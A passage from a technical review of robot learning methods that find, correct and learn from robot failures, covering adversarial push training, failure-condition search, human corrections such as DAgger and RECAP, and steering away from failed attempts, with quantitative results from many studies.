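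In a second experiment, the team trained a controller with random pushes that all came from roughly in front or behind. The first adversary made the robot fall to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted leftward pushes better, but a second adversary found that it was still weak against rightward ones. Retraining on those made it stronger on both sides. In these experiments, each adversary converged on one way of toppling the robot, so repairing one weakness could leave others in place.

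For the stronger controller, retraining replaced the random disturbances with the adversary's attacks with a probability of only 5%. New adversaries then failed to topple the robot running the retrained controller, in simulation or on hardware, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also stayed up when an operator pushed it during these attacks. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance with the original controller but recovered with the retrained one. With the retrained controller, it also crossed steep, sandy and slippery ground outdoors.

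This is much better evidence than repeating the old attacks would give, but a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. For example, the adversary with the flipped reward failed against a controller that another adversary toppled every time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find every weakness, and they did not attack the controller's view of the terrain, which includes 208 height readings.

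### The cost of over-caution

The 5% share was low because adversarial disturbances topple robots easily, and Shi and colleagues warn that applying them to a large share of the training robots can make the policy over-cautious.

The trade-off is the same as in the earlier example of a fast and a slow policy on slippery floors. If an adversary topples the normal gait in a share $\alpha$ of training attempts, and a careful gait never falls but gives up a share $c$ of the reward on every attempt, training prefers the careful gait whenever

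$$c < \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, the policy can lose at most 5% of its reward for the sake of safety, whereas $\alpha = 50\%$ would let it lose almost half, perhaps by hardly moving. But with $\alpha$ as low as 5%, training would also reject a defence that lowers the reward by 10%, however useful it might be on a real staircase.

Retraining the controller seems to have had very little downside. On four kinds of terrain, its average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 m/s, and its average joint torque rose by at most 0.42 newton-metres.

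Concentrating training on failures can also make a policy worse at ordinary cases, because it trains on them less. He et al. trained a small network to predict which situations lead to failure, collected extra data in those situations, and trained a specialist policy on it. On LIBERO, the specialist failed in 2.13% of attempts, compared with 1.87% for the original policy. On RoboTwin, a set of two-armed tasks, it failed in 16.3%, compared with 14.4%.

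They therefore kept both policies and used the specialist only when the predicted risk was high. This reduced failures to 1.40% and 13.3%. On RoboTwin, the combination fixed 19 failures and caused 8 new ones in 1,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 5% of the time. In both benchmarks, the risk prediction also relied on exact object data from the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have.

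### Mapping the conditions under which an arm fails

A robot arm may fail because of the colour of the table or the size of the cube rather than a push. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses deep RL to map these conditions.

The method starts with recorded successes and failures of the policy under varied conditions. A network learns to turn each image and a short description into a list of 512 numbers, so that runs with the same outcome lie close together and runs with different outcomes lie far apart. A deep-RL agent then moves through this space and earns reward when the nearest recorded run is a failure. The reward is smaller if the agent moves far from the recorded runs or keeps returning to the same point. After training, the agent's preferences rank the conditions by how likely the policy is to fail in them.

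The search computes every score from runs already on the map, so it needs no new robot runs but can't confirm a failure.

Sagar and colleagues tested the ranking on 500 pairs, each containing one success and one failure. Their agent ranked 80.7% of pairs correctly on average over three simulated tasks. GPT-4o, given five examples, ranked 54.3% correctly, and guessing would give 50%. On variations that the agent hadn't trained on, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 80%. With a real arm, it ranked four objects, including one new to it, in the right order of difficulty, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

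Retraining a simulated cube-lifting policy on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest raised its success over 21 variations in colour, size and lighting from 67.9% to 92.8%. Training on all known failures used seven times as much data and reached only 85.5%. The choice of failures may explain the gap, but the results look noisy. With other selections, training on five failures gave 81.3% and training on six gave 64.8%, below the starting policy's 67.9%.

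The researchers tested the policy on the same 21 variations before and after retraining, and didn't search the retrained policy for new weaknesses. The result is good evidence that retraining worked on those colours, sizes and lights, but it is unknown whether a new search would find the policy failing on, say, a striped table.

### Rebuilding one real failure

*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) starts from a failure that has already happened. The robot plans with a skill effect model, a network that predicts how an action such as "pick and place" changes the relations between objects. In one failure, the robot put capsules into cups and then planned as if the capsules would stay behind when it moved the cups.

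The robot detects a failure when the relations it observes after an action don't match those its model predicted. It rebuilds the scene in a simulator from simple shapes such as boxes and drawers, and repeats the action there. If the simulated result matches the real one, the error is in the model, and training in the simulator can improve it. If not, the method attributes the failure to the simulation-to-reality gap and sets it aside.

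For a usable failure, the method creates 20 variants of the scene. It starts with 20 candidate scenes $x_i$ and repeatedly adjusts them all together:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \frac{\eta}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\Big[k(x_j,x_i)\,\nabla_{x_j}\ln P(x_j) + \nabla_{x_j}k(x_j,x_i)\Big]$$

$P(x)$ is high when a scene has the same relations as the failed one, such as a capsule in each cup. The function $k$ measures how similar two scenes are, and $\eta$ is the step size. The first term pulls the scenes towards the failure, and the second pushes them apart so that they don't all become copies. The same procedure then picks actions for which the model's predictions are least certain. The simulator runs all 20, and the model trains on the outcomes.

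The table gives success rates on a simulated table-tidying task, with 300 trials per method.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Original model, trained on 40,000 simulated actions | 11% |
| 20 more general examples | 13% |
| 2,000 more general examples | 16% |
| Replanning after a failure, no retraining | 24% |
| Variants of the failure with random scenes, same action | 48% |
| Variants found one at a time by gradient descent | 45% |
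| Variants found by random sampling | 53% |
| Fail2Progress | 86% |

Twenty well-chosen examples raised success far more than 2,000 general ones. Cruder ways of building variants still raised success to around 50%, so about half of the total gain came from targeting the failure, and the rest came from choosing varied scenes and informative actions. With two other skill effect models, Fail2Progress reached 80% and 72% success.

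What the model learned also carried over to larger scenes. In a second simulated task, the robot had to move several objects together in one container. After retraining only on scenes with three objects, the model succeeded 87% of the time with three objects and 71% with seven. The larger scenes were new, but they tested the same kind of failure, since the robot still mainly had to predict that contents move with their container. On a real mobile robot, success was around 80%, with ten trials for each method and number of objects. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%.

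### Failures that the retraining never included

If a policy passes the tests it has just trained on, that shows only that the training worked on those tests. A new search for failures, new hardware trials, or failures found in someone else's search can show whether the policy also works in other cases.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this last kind of test on VLAs in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*. Their method, Q-DEG, varies 25 features of a LIBERO scene, such as object positions, camera pose and lighting, and runs the VLA four times in each version. It looks for scenes where the VLA often fails, and favours those that produce unusual activity inside the network, so that it doesn't keep finding the same weakness. The VLA then trains on its occasional successes in those scenes. Q-DEG therefore skips any scene where all four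 runs fail, and can't correct failures in scenes where the VLA never succeeds.

For comparison, the team also varied scenes at random and ran a search aimed only at high failure rates. They set aside a fifth of the scenes from each search for testing. The table gives success rates for π0.5.

| Test scenes | Original | Trained on random scenes | Trained on failure-only search | Trained on Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
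| Ordinary tasks | 98.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| Random | 77.4% | 78.0% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| Failure-only search | 55.0% | 49.4% | 69.2% | 58.0% |
| Q-DEG | 38.0% | 61.8% | 70.5% | 81.8% |

After training on Q-DEG's scenes, π0.5 gained 44 points on similar scenes but only 3 on those from the failure-only search. If Zhao and colleagues had tested only on Q-DEG's scenes, π0.5 would have looked far more robust than it was. OpenVLA-OFT gained 30 points on the failure-only scenes. π0-FAST gained only 1 point on Q-DEG's own scenes and lost 7 on the ordinary tasks. On those tasks, π0.5's failure rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.4%.

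All three searches targeted the original VLA rather than the retrained policy, so these scenes would reveal any weakness created by retraining only by chance.

*OneSteer* (2026) retrained a humanoid's policy on 329 motion clips, chosen because the policy's plans for them varied widely, which often signals a coming failure. The retrained policy succeeded on 48% of 110 clips that the original policy had failed, all showing kinds of movement left out of the retraining. Retraining on 329 clips drawn at random from the same pool gave 35%, so most of the improvement came from the extra training and a smaller part from picking likely failures.

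A drop in the overall failure rate is useful evidence too, provided that the test conditions come from the full range that the robot will meet. If testers deliberately pick many hard scenes to save time, they can correct for it by importance sampling. With $P(s)$ as the natural frequency of scene $s$ and $q(s)$ as the frequency with which they picked it, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]$$

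A scene picked ten times as often as it would normally occur counts for a tenth as much. He and colleagues used this weighting to estimate how often a real robot arm failed to pick up a banana. Their combined policy lowered the estimated failure rate from 11.2% to 3.7%, while a policy trained on randomly collected data raised it to 18.1%. These figures are very rough because, after weighting, their 50 trials carried about as much information as 12 ordinary ones.

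The numbers for the simulated Go2 are firmer. Six rounds of searching for failures and retraining on them lowered its failure rate from 3.6 to 2.4 per 10,000 runs. After each round, new runs were used to find the remaining failures. Lowering the predicted risk at which the specialist takes over reduced the rate further, to 1.5 per 10,000.

Other searches vary the object's shape or the terrain, which the searches above hold fixed. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes small changes to an object's shape until a policy can no longer grasp or insert it. *FCTS* (2026) generates new training terrain for a four-legged robot from records of where and why it failed, then tests the policy on courses built from scans of industrial and disaster sites. A policy that withstands one of these searches can still have all the weaknesses that another would find.

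### When the simulator can't reproduce the failure

All of these methods depend on the simulator, which can mislead them in two ways.

A simulator can produce failures that don't exist in reality. A search that maximises failures will find errors in the simulated physics as readily as faults in the policy, and retraining on failures caused by those errors wastes effort or makes the policy needlessly cautious. The agreement between simulation and hardware at 2° and 3° is therefore among the most valuable results in the ETH Zurich study. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) notes that, for generated scenes in general, nobody has exhaustively tested whether performance across simulated variants predicts real-world performance.

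A real failure may also be missing from the simulator. Fail2Progress checks for this and sets such failures aside, so it learns nothing from them. The check can also be wrong, because a crude reconstruction may make a bad prediction look like a simulator fault, or the reverse. When Huang and colleagues added noise to the robot's depth data, the simulated and real results disagreed more often and retraining helped less. Their simulator also used preset friction and simple rigid shapes, so a failure caused by a slippery cup or a soft bag might not appear in any of the 20 variants.

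One remedy is to correct the simulator before searching it for failures. *QuadVerse* (2026) adds a learned correction to the simulated physics of a four-legged robot and retrains the walking policy. In five real walking tasks with ten trials each, the robot followed its intended path more closely than before. As with ASAP, the recordings used to learn the correction have to contain the effect that the simulator lacks. Training with random joint torques, as Cha and colleagues do, doesn't require such recordings, but it prepares a policy for unknown disturbances in general and can't target the one that caused a particular fall.

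If neither remedy works, the training data has to come from the physical robot, through human corrections or the robot's own attempts. Collecting this data is slower than in simulation and can break things, but the data reflects the effects of whatever friction, wear and soft materials caused the failure.

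## Learning from human corrections and from the outcomes of attempts

Using a robot produces two kinds of training data that no simulator supplies: people's corrections and the outcomes of real attempts. Corrections are easy to use because they work like extra demonstrations. Outcomes are harder to use because a single success-or-failure label covers thousands of motor commands, most of which had little effect on the result.

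### Labels for the states a policy reaches

The standard way to learn from corrections is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in the paper that gave the linear bound on compounding error. A policy first learns from an expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the right action, including those reached by mistake. These labelled states join the demonstrations, a new policy trains on all the data, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can also control some of the steps, because a poor policy would otherwise collect many states that a better one never visits.

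DAgger corrects the mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches. For example, the data now includes what to do when a gripper has drifted to the left of a cup. Suppose the policy still makes one mistake per thousand steps in the states it visits, and the expert can recover from any mistake after losing three steps. A 200-step attempt then loses at most 0.6 steps on average, compared with 18.8 in the worst case for plain imitation. DAgger does less to prevent the first mistake, or to help after a mistake that nobody can undo.

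Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people give worse labels when they don't fully control the car. A driver whose steering has no effect gets no feedback, and randomly shared control feels like a lag in the steering. In their human-gated version, the policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over completely, brings the car back to safety and returns control. The method adds only these recoveries to the training data.

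Kelly and colleagues compared their human-gated version of DAgger with the original on a car that had to weave between parked vehicles. Each method started from 10,000 demonstrated actions and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the policy took more of the control. They warn that their method doesn't suit tasks where a person can't spot danger and react quickly, and balancing a humanoid that topples in two seconds is probably such a task.

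The recordings also begin only when the person takes over, so they contain examples of recovering from a problem but no label for the action that caused it.

### RECAP: from outcomes to tags

Physical Intelligence's method RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies) fills that gap by learning from whole attempts. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it to train $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a VLA descended from π0.5.

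The robot attempts a task many times, sometimes alone and sometimes with a person ready to take over. People then judge whether each attempt succeeded, and the reward depends only on that label and the time taken:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. In a successful attempt, the rewards from any step onward add up to minus the number of steps remaining. In a failed attempt, the sum is much lower.

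A value function learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction. It divides the range of possible totals into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each. The value $V$ is the average of the bins, weighted by these probabilities. For a badly creased shirt that the robot sometimes folds neatly and sometimes doesn't, the value function can therefore assign some probability to a short remaining time and some to failure. Amin and colleagues scale the totals to between −1 and 0 so that tasks of different lengths are comparable.

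The advantage compares what happened over the next 50 steps with what the value function expected:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the robot's observation at step $t$. At 50 commands a second, 50 steps take one second.

For a worked example, leave the values in steps and suppose that a robot folding a shirt has $V(o_t) = -3{,}000$, or about a minute to go. One second later, after a clean pull on the sleeve, $V$ has risen to −2,900. The 50 steps cost 50 points of reward, so

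$$A_t = -50 - 2{,}900 + 3{,}000 = +50$$

The action saved 50 steps compared with the value function's estimate. If the sleeve had slipped and $V$ had dropped to −3,400, the advantage would have been −450.

Each action then gets a tag, "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeds a cut-off and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Amin and colleagues usually set the cut-off so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counts as positive. If the cut-off in the example is +20, the clean pull gets a positive tag and the slip a negative one. An action that went exactly as expected has an advantage of 0, so it also gets a negative tag. Actions taken while a person was in control always get a positive tag, whatever their advantage.

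The policy trains on all of this data by ordinary imitation, with the tag as part of its text input. On the robot, the input always contains the positive tag. Suppose that in similar states 30% of the recorded actions smooth the sleeve first and 70% fold straight away, and that 80% of the smoothing actions and 20% of the others have positive tags. Smoothing then makes up

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 63\%$$

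of the positively tagged actions, so a policy that has learned the data well will now smooth first about 63% of the time instead of 30%. Training leaves out the tag 30% of the time, which also lets the team strengthen this shift at run time by exaggerating the difference between the tagged and untagged predictions. Pushing that too far makes the motions overly aggressive.

The tag can only make recorded actions more or less common. If no recorded action smooths the sleeve, asking the policy for a positive action won't produce one that does. New solutions have to come from random variation in the policy or from a person's corrections. Amin and colleagues list better exploration as future work.

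Failed attempts stay in the training data. The value function learns from them to recognize failure, and many of the negatively tagged actions come from them. A good grasp early in a failed attempt can still get a positive tag, because the advantage is computed from only the next second of the attempt. At least one review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), describes RECAP as discarding failures and using a vision-language model to label success. Amin and colleagues instead describe labels provided by people and a training set that included everything collected so far.

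After each round of attempts, the team retrains both networks, starting again from the pretrained versions because they found this helps avoid gradual drift. The policy's pretraining, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, already used the tags.

### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a fixed pair of arms with three cameras. They mainly measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. The table lists the data they collected for each task and compares the final policy with the one trained before any practice on the robot.

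| Task | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Double espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Cardboard boxes in a factory | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and labelling |
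| One T-shirt, collar facing up | About 1,000 | 658 | 97% success |

These are long, messy jobs by the standards of robot learning. Making an espresso involves grinding and tamping the coffee, locking the holder into a commercial machine and serving the cup, all within 200 seconds. More data didn't always help right away; throughput on the boxes fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

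Much of the gain came from speed. The final success rate on espresso was above 90%. If failures fell from 20% to 10%, successes per attempt rose by only an eighth, so faster attempts must account for most of the doubling. The reward encourages speed by subtracting a point for every step.

The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight, which Physical Intelligence called "an entire day" in its announcement. At 200 seconds per attempt, 13 hours allows 234 attempts, and a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would fail about 23 of them. The run shows that the system can keep working through a long day, but Amin and colleagues don't report how many drinks were spoiled or how often someone had to help.

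The collar experiment tested whether RECAP can remove one specific fault. The researchers laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the starting policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of practice, the policy folded it correctly 97% of the time. The improvement was big, but the test covered only one shirt in one starting position. The main text attributes the improvement to practice alone, with no corrections, but the appendix lists 280 and 378 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. Unless the appendix is wrong, the result can't show what practice achieves by itself.

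### Practice, corrections or just more data

Nobody corrected the robot during its attempts with T-shirts and shorts, so its 50% gain in throughput on that task shows that a policy can improve without corrections, though people still had to judge the outcomes. For espresso, boxes and varied laundry, the team didn't train one policy on the corrections alone and another on the unaided attempts alone, so how much each contributed is unknown.

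The best evidence that the tags helped, and not just the extra data, comes from a comparison on the T-shirts and shorts. Two other methods learned from the same attempts, and both struggled to improve on the starting policy. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage. It reached a reasonable success rate but produced much slower policies. PPO, a standard deep-RL algorithm, stayed stable on the recorded data only when each update changed the policy very little, and it performed poorly. However, AWR and PPO started from a model pretrained without tags, so part of RECAP's lead could come from its pretraining.

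Other groups have run more tightly controlled studies, mostly in simulation. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 629 failures of one π0.5 policy on ten groups of simulated tasks. For some of these failures, a person took over at about the moment things went wrong and finished the task. The researchers then trained the policy further in several ways, with the same number of updates each time, and tested it on held-out failures.

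| Further training | Recovers from a failure | Succeeds from a normal start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| The original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Corrections only | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Half corrections, half demonstrations | 45.3% | 27.5% |

The second row rules out extra training as the explanation, so the corrections themselves taught the policy to recover. Adding the policy's failed attempts and a learned value function gave 53.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

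The last column is alarming, but the bottom row is the closest to DAgger and RECAP, which both keep the original demonstrations in the training data. Part of the loss is due to slowness rather than forgetting. The person steered with a device that produced slower motions than those in the demonstrations, and the policy learned to move slowly too. The whole experiment used one operator, with one training run per method.

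*SimPT* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared RECAP with human-gated DAgger on the same data, using a motion planner with exact positions from the simulator in place of the person. Over seven two-armed tasks and 1,400 test attempts per method, the starting policy succeeded 67.3% of the time, RECAP 76.5%, and human-gated DAgger, which simply copies the corrections, 82.1%.

They blame the value function, which can memorise how each attempt ended when there are few to learn from. Its predictions then jump around for reasons unrelated to the robot's actions. They split the attempts into five groups, predicted the values for each group with a network trained on the other four, and smoothed the results over time. This raised RECAP to 79.4%, which was still below plain copying. On a physical robot that plugged in a network cable, the same change raised success from 18 to 24 of 25 attempts. The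 new version solved every case that the old one had solved and six more, and a split this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

Tags can also change a policy's behavior without making it better than plain imitation. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a small simulated arm to move a chess king between named squares. The policy succeeded 30% of the time with a positive tag, 26% without a tag and 24% with a negative tag. The tag shifted the policy in the right direction, but no version beat plain imitation of the demonstrations by more than the noise. Training on about 1,000 attempts with corrections from an automatic coach gave no consistent gain either. Their versions lacked RECAP's tagged pretraining and human corrections, and either omission could explain the difference in results.

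These results are good evidence that corrections teach recovery. The evidence that tags provide a further benefit is weaker and comes mainly from Physical Intelligence's own robots. I suspect tags are most useful when there are hundreds of real attempts, the corrections vary in quality, and speed matters. Wang and colleagues' simulation favours copying because the planner's corrections were reliable and every method was scored on success alone.

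### A humanoid that stopped after one bag

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues, 2026) adapted RECAP to a Unitree G1 humanoid with Nvidia's GR00T N1.6. The robot had to take a bag of crisps from a box, turn, place it on a supermarket shelf, and turn back for the next one. The table shows results from 50 attempts per policy and the longest series of bags the robot placed without anyone resetting it.

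| Policy | Success | Seconds per bag | Bags in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on demonstrations | 0% | – | 0 |
| Improved data and set-up | 32% | 24.3 | 4 |
| First round of RECAP | 42% | 22.4 | 1 |
| Second round of RECAP | 22% | 21.1 | 1 |

Most of the progress came before RECAP, from engineering such as adding wrist cameras, cleaning up the demonstrations and matching the recording rate to the control rate. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 32% and 42% about 40% of the time. The drop after the second round is more likely to be real, since chance would produce one that large only about 5% of the time.

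The researchers suspect that the robot's own attempts came to dominate the training data and narrowed its behaviour. Restarting from the original model each round, as Amin and colleagues recommend, didn't prevent this. The data set was also small, with 116 unaided attempts over both rounds, 75 of which failed. A humanoid that shifts its feet and waist rarely sees the same scene twice, which makes it harder to learn reliable values from so few attempts.

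The results in the last column have a clearer cause. The value function gave its highest value to the moment the bag was on the shelf. Turning back towards the box moved the robot away from that moment, so those actions got a low advantage and negative tags, and the policy learned to stop after one bag. The rewards that simulated robots got for standing still had the same kind of fault. A success label defines the task as much as a hand-written reward does, and this one left out turning back for the next bag.

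### Practising without breaking things

RECAP collects a batch of attempts, retrains the policy, and then collects another batch. Other methods update the policy continuously while the robot practises. They add random variation to the robot's actions to find better ones, though some of these variations make it knock things over.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, set out to prevent the failures that a person would have to clear up, such as a broken glass or a ball that has rolled out of reach. Before practice begins, people record three sets of demonstrations: the task done properly, escapes from near-failures, and failures themselves. From these the system learns a task policy, a recovery policy, and a model that predicts what will happen over the next few steps. Before each action, the model estimates the risk

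$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+H} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\; P(\text{failure at step } i)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives later failures less weight. If the risk is above a limit, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. The task policy keeps learning from whatever happens, while the other two networks stay fixed.

In four simulated tasks, this reduced the number of episodes with such a failure by 43.6% on average, compared with the same learning algorithm without the safeguard. On a physical Franka arm, over three tasks with 50 practice episodes each, failures fell by 73.1%. Even with the safeguard, each simulated training run included between about 900 and 3,400 failed episodes, which is far too many if each one breaks something.

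The team also reports better task performance on the physical arm, by 11.3% on average. This result is less convincing because the policies with the safeguard started with higher scores on all three tasks and, on two of them, improved less during practice than the policies without it. Like other learned safety filters, the safeguard probably protects least against kinds of failure that nobody demonstrated.

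### What people still have to do

All of these methods need a lot of human work. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP relies on people to judge attempts, correct the robot and reset the scene. In *FailPoint-X*, Li and colleagues recorded 14.0 hours of active control for their corrections and another 5.4 hours of marking where failures began. None of the researchers tested whether spending the same hours on new demonstrations would have helped as much, which a company would want to know when deciding how to use its operators.

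Automation can replace some of this work in simulation. The planner in *SimPT* recovered from 98.9% of the policy's failures without human help. But it relied on exact object positions, which aren't available in a real kitchen. A planner that could recover from failures there might make the learned policy unnecessary.

A second objection is that RECAP needs tuning for each task. The method is general, but each policy in the experiments specialized in one task and had its own practice data. For the T-shirts and shorts, the team also raised the cut-off so that only about 10% of the data counted as positive, because the starting policy was reliable but slow. Other groups would have to find such settings themselves. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compared its method with a reproduction of RECAP because the official code and trained models weren't available when the paper was submitted. Results may also depend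 on the model. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) compared tagging, weighting and filtering the training data for three VLAs and found that the best method varied. For one of them, filtering beat tagging in every matched comparison.

Corrections can also be poor. An operator who hesitates for three seconds before regrasping a cup produces 150 steps of hesitation, all tagged as positive. In *FailPoint-X*, about 11% of the practised operator's rescue attempts failed, and the researchers trained only on the successful ones. Amin and colleagues write that interrupting a robot is disruptive and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's unaided attempts to improve speed and finer details. On the T-shirts and shorts, the policy became nearly as fast as the operators, which made useful corrections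 hard to give.

Corrections could instead be tagged by their advantage, like the rest of the data. This would catch the hesitation in them, but rescues are valuable, and a value function that has seen few of them might misjudge them. Amin and colleagues found it useful to tag all corrections positive, and the RECAP baseline in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, does the same. Amin and colleagues report no comparison without this rule, so it is still unknown how much copying bad corrections hurts performance.

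## What failed attempts add to training

When a person takes over from a robot, the recording contains the right actions for a situation the policy handled badly. A recording of a failed attempt without a correction shows only something that didn't work, not what would have worked or when the attempt went wrong.

One attempt at packing a phone into its box, a task from a study discussed below, lasts about 3,500 recorded steps. If the lid topples at the end, a policy that learned to avoid all of those steps would get worse at the parts that went well, such as picking up the charger. Even if somebody finds the faulty step, the better action isn't obvious. Each action sets 16 numbers (seven joints and a gripper for each arm), so a bad combination has countless alternatives, most of them no better.

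RECAP uses a value function to estimate which moments went badly, and relies on the rest of the data to include better behavior. Other recent methods use failed attempts differently.

### Steering away from failing actions

In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) added a second action generator to the VLA π0.5. The first generator learns from successful attempts, and the second learns only from attempts that failed when the policy ran by itself. Both share one vision-language backbone.

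At each small step from random noise to an action chunk, the two generators predict directions $v_{\text{succ}}$ and $v_{\text{fail}}$, and the robot's software combines them:

$$v = v_{\text{succ}} - \lambda\, v_{\text{fail}}, \qquad \lambda = \alpha\,\big(1 - \cos(v_{\text{succ}}, v_{\text{fail}})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite, and $\alpha$ is a constant, usually 1. While the arm is still reaching for a cup, good and bad attempts look much alike, so $\lambda$ stays near zero and the second generator has little effect. If failed attempts tend to close the gripper too early, the directions diverge and the subtraction pushes the action away from closing. The method does this without anyone having to mark when a failure began. Its weakness is that the generators can also differ for harmless reasons, for instance if most failed attempts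 approached from the left.

The table gives average success on five simulated tasks, with 150 attempts at each.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 56.0% |
| Plus failures that a motion planner had corrected | 70.0% |
| Plus steering with a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.05 | 74.0% |
| Plus steering with the varying $\lambda$ | 80.3% |

Corrected failures, which are in effect extra successes, produced more than half of the total gain. Their share was even larger with unfamiliar objects and cluttered scenes, where corrections raised average success from 13.8% to 49.8% and steering added another 8 points.

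Steering also helped when the policy had only the original demonstrations and uncorrected failures, raising success from 71.3% to 81.3% on one task and from 38.6% to 50.7% on another. This is better evidence that uncorrected failures contain useful information. On a task with a can and a banana, 750 failures gave most of the benefit of 1,500. Too much steering removed the gain at stacking cubes, where success with $\alpha = 5$ was 76.0%, about the same as without steering.

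Zheng and colleagues ran the same trained network on a physical arm with and without steering. It picked up a yellow cube in 46 of 50 trials with steering and 25 of 50 without. Because the network was the same, extra training can't explain the gap, but the test covered only one cube in five starting positions. The main experiments also didn't test a second generator trained on something other than failures, so they don't show whether steering needs failure data to help.

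### A minus sign for failure

In the method of Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization*, failures change the policy itself. The policy generates a motion $\tau_i$, the software adds a little random noise, and the robot executes the noisy version $\hat\tau_i$. A success scores $J_i = 1$ and a failure $J_i = -1$. Training then adjusts the policy to reduce

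$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i\,\|\hat\tau_i - \tau_i\|^2$$

while holding the executed motions $\hat\tau_i$ fixed. After a success, the policy's own motion moves towards the noisy version that worked. After a failure, it moves away from the noisy version. If the noise shifted the gripper 3 mm to the left and the grasp failed, the policy learns to reach slightly further to the right.

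A single failure is poor evidence that the noise was harmful, because the noise may have had nothing to do with the outcome. The method also gives every step of the attempt the same sign, including the good steps. It therefore depends on averaging over many attempts, so that irrelevant noise cancels out and the effect of harmful noise remains.

The averaging also shows how much a failure can add. Let $p$ be the success rate, and let $m_S$ and $m_F$ be the average noise in successful and failed attempts. The noise averages to zero overall, so

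$$p\,m_S + (1-p)\,m_F = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m_F = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,m_S$$

The average failure, given a negative weight, therefore pushes the policy in the same direction as the average success. But if the policy succeeds 90% of the time, the average failure gives a signal nine times as strong as the average success. At a success rate of 32%, its signal is only about half as strong.

The only test of the minus sign, which compared two learning curves on a set of simulated tasks, is consistent with this. Success rose faster when training included failures than when it used only successes.

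On a physical robot, the full method raised success at grasping a bowl from 32 to 54 of 100 trials. Each of the 150 updates used eight successes and two failures, because keeping failures in the minority made learning more stable. At the starting success rate, collecting eight successes takes about 25 attempts, so about 15 of the 17 failures would go unused. Yao and colleagues did not test training without failures on the physical robot, so it is unclear how much the failures contributed to the improvement.

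### Learning where success ends

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, used failures to choose plans and kept them out of motor control. Their system, VINE, has a planner and a low-level controller, both built on π0. The controller learns only from successes. The planner describes the scene as a list of objects and their relations, proposes sub-goals such as "pick up spoon", and predicts the scene that would follow each one. It then searches for the sequence with the best score, where the score of a predicted scene $n$ is

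$$V(n) = \Pr(\text{the robot reaches success before failure} \mid n)$$

The training target for $V$ is 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 at the end of a failed one. For earlier scenes, the target is slightly below the value of the next scene. A scene that occurs in both kinds of attempt gets a value in between, so the method attributes a failure to the sub-goal after which the value drops. In one task, the robot has to put something in a drawer that already contains a can. The robot can leave it there, push it aside or take it out, and the recorded failures help the planner predict which choice will work.

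People recorded 450 attempts at putting plugs into a power strip, nearly half of which failed, and 240 attempts at packing the drawer. The table shows average success in simulation.

| System | Learned from failures | Plugs | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | No | 47.7% | 67.5% |
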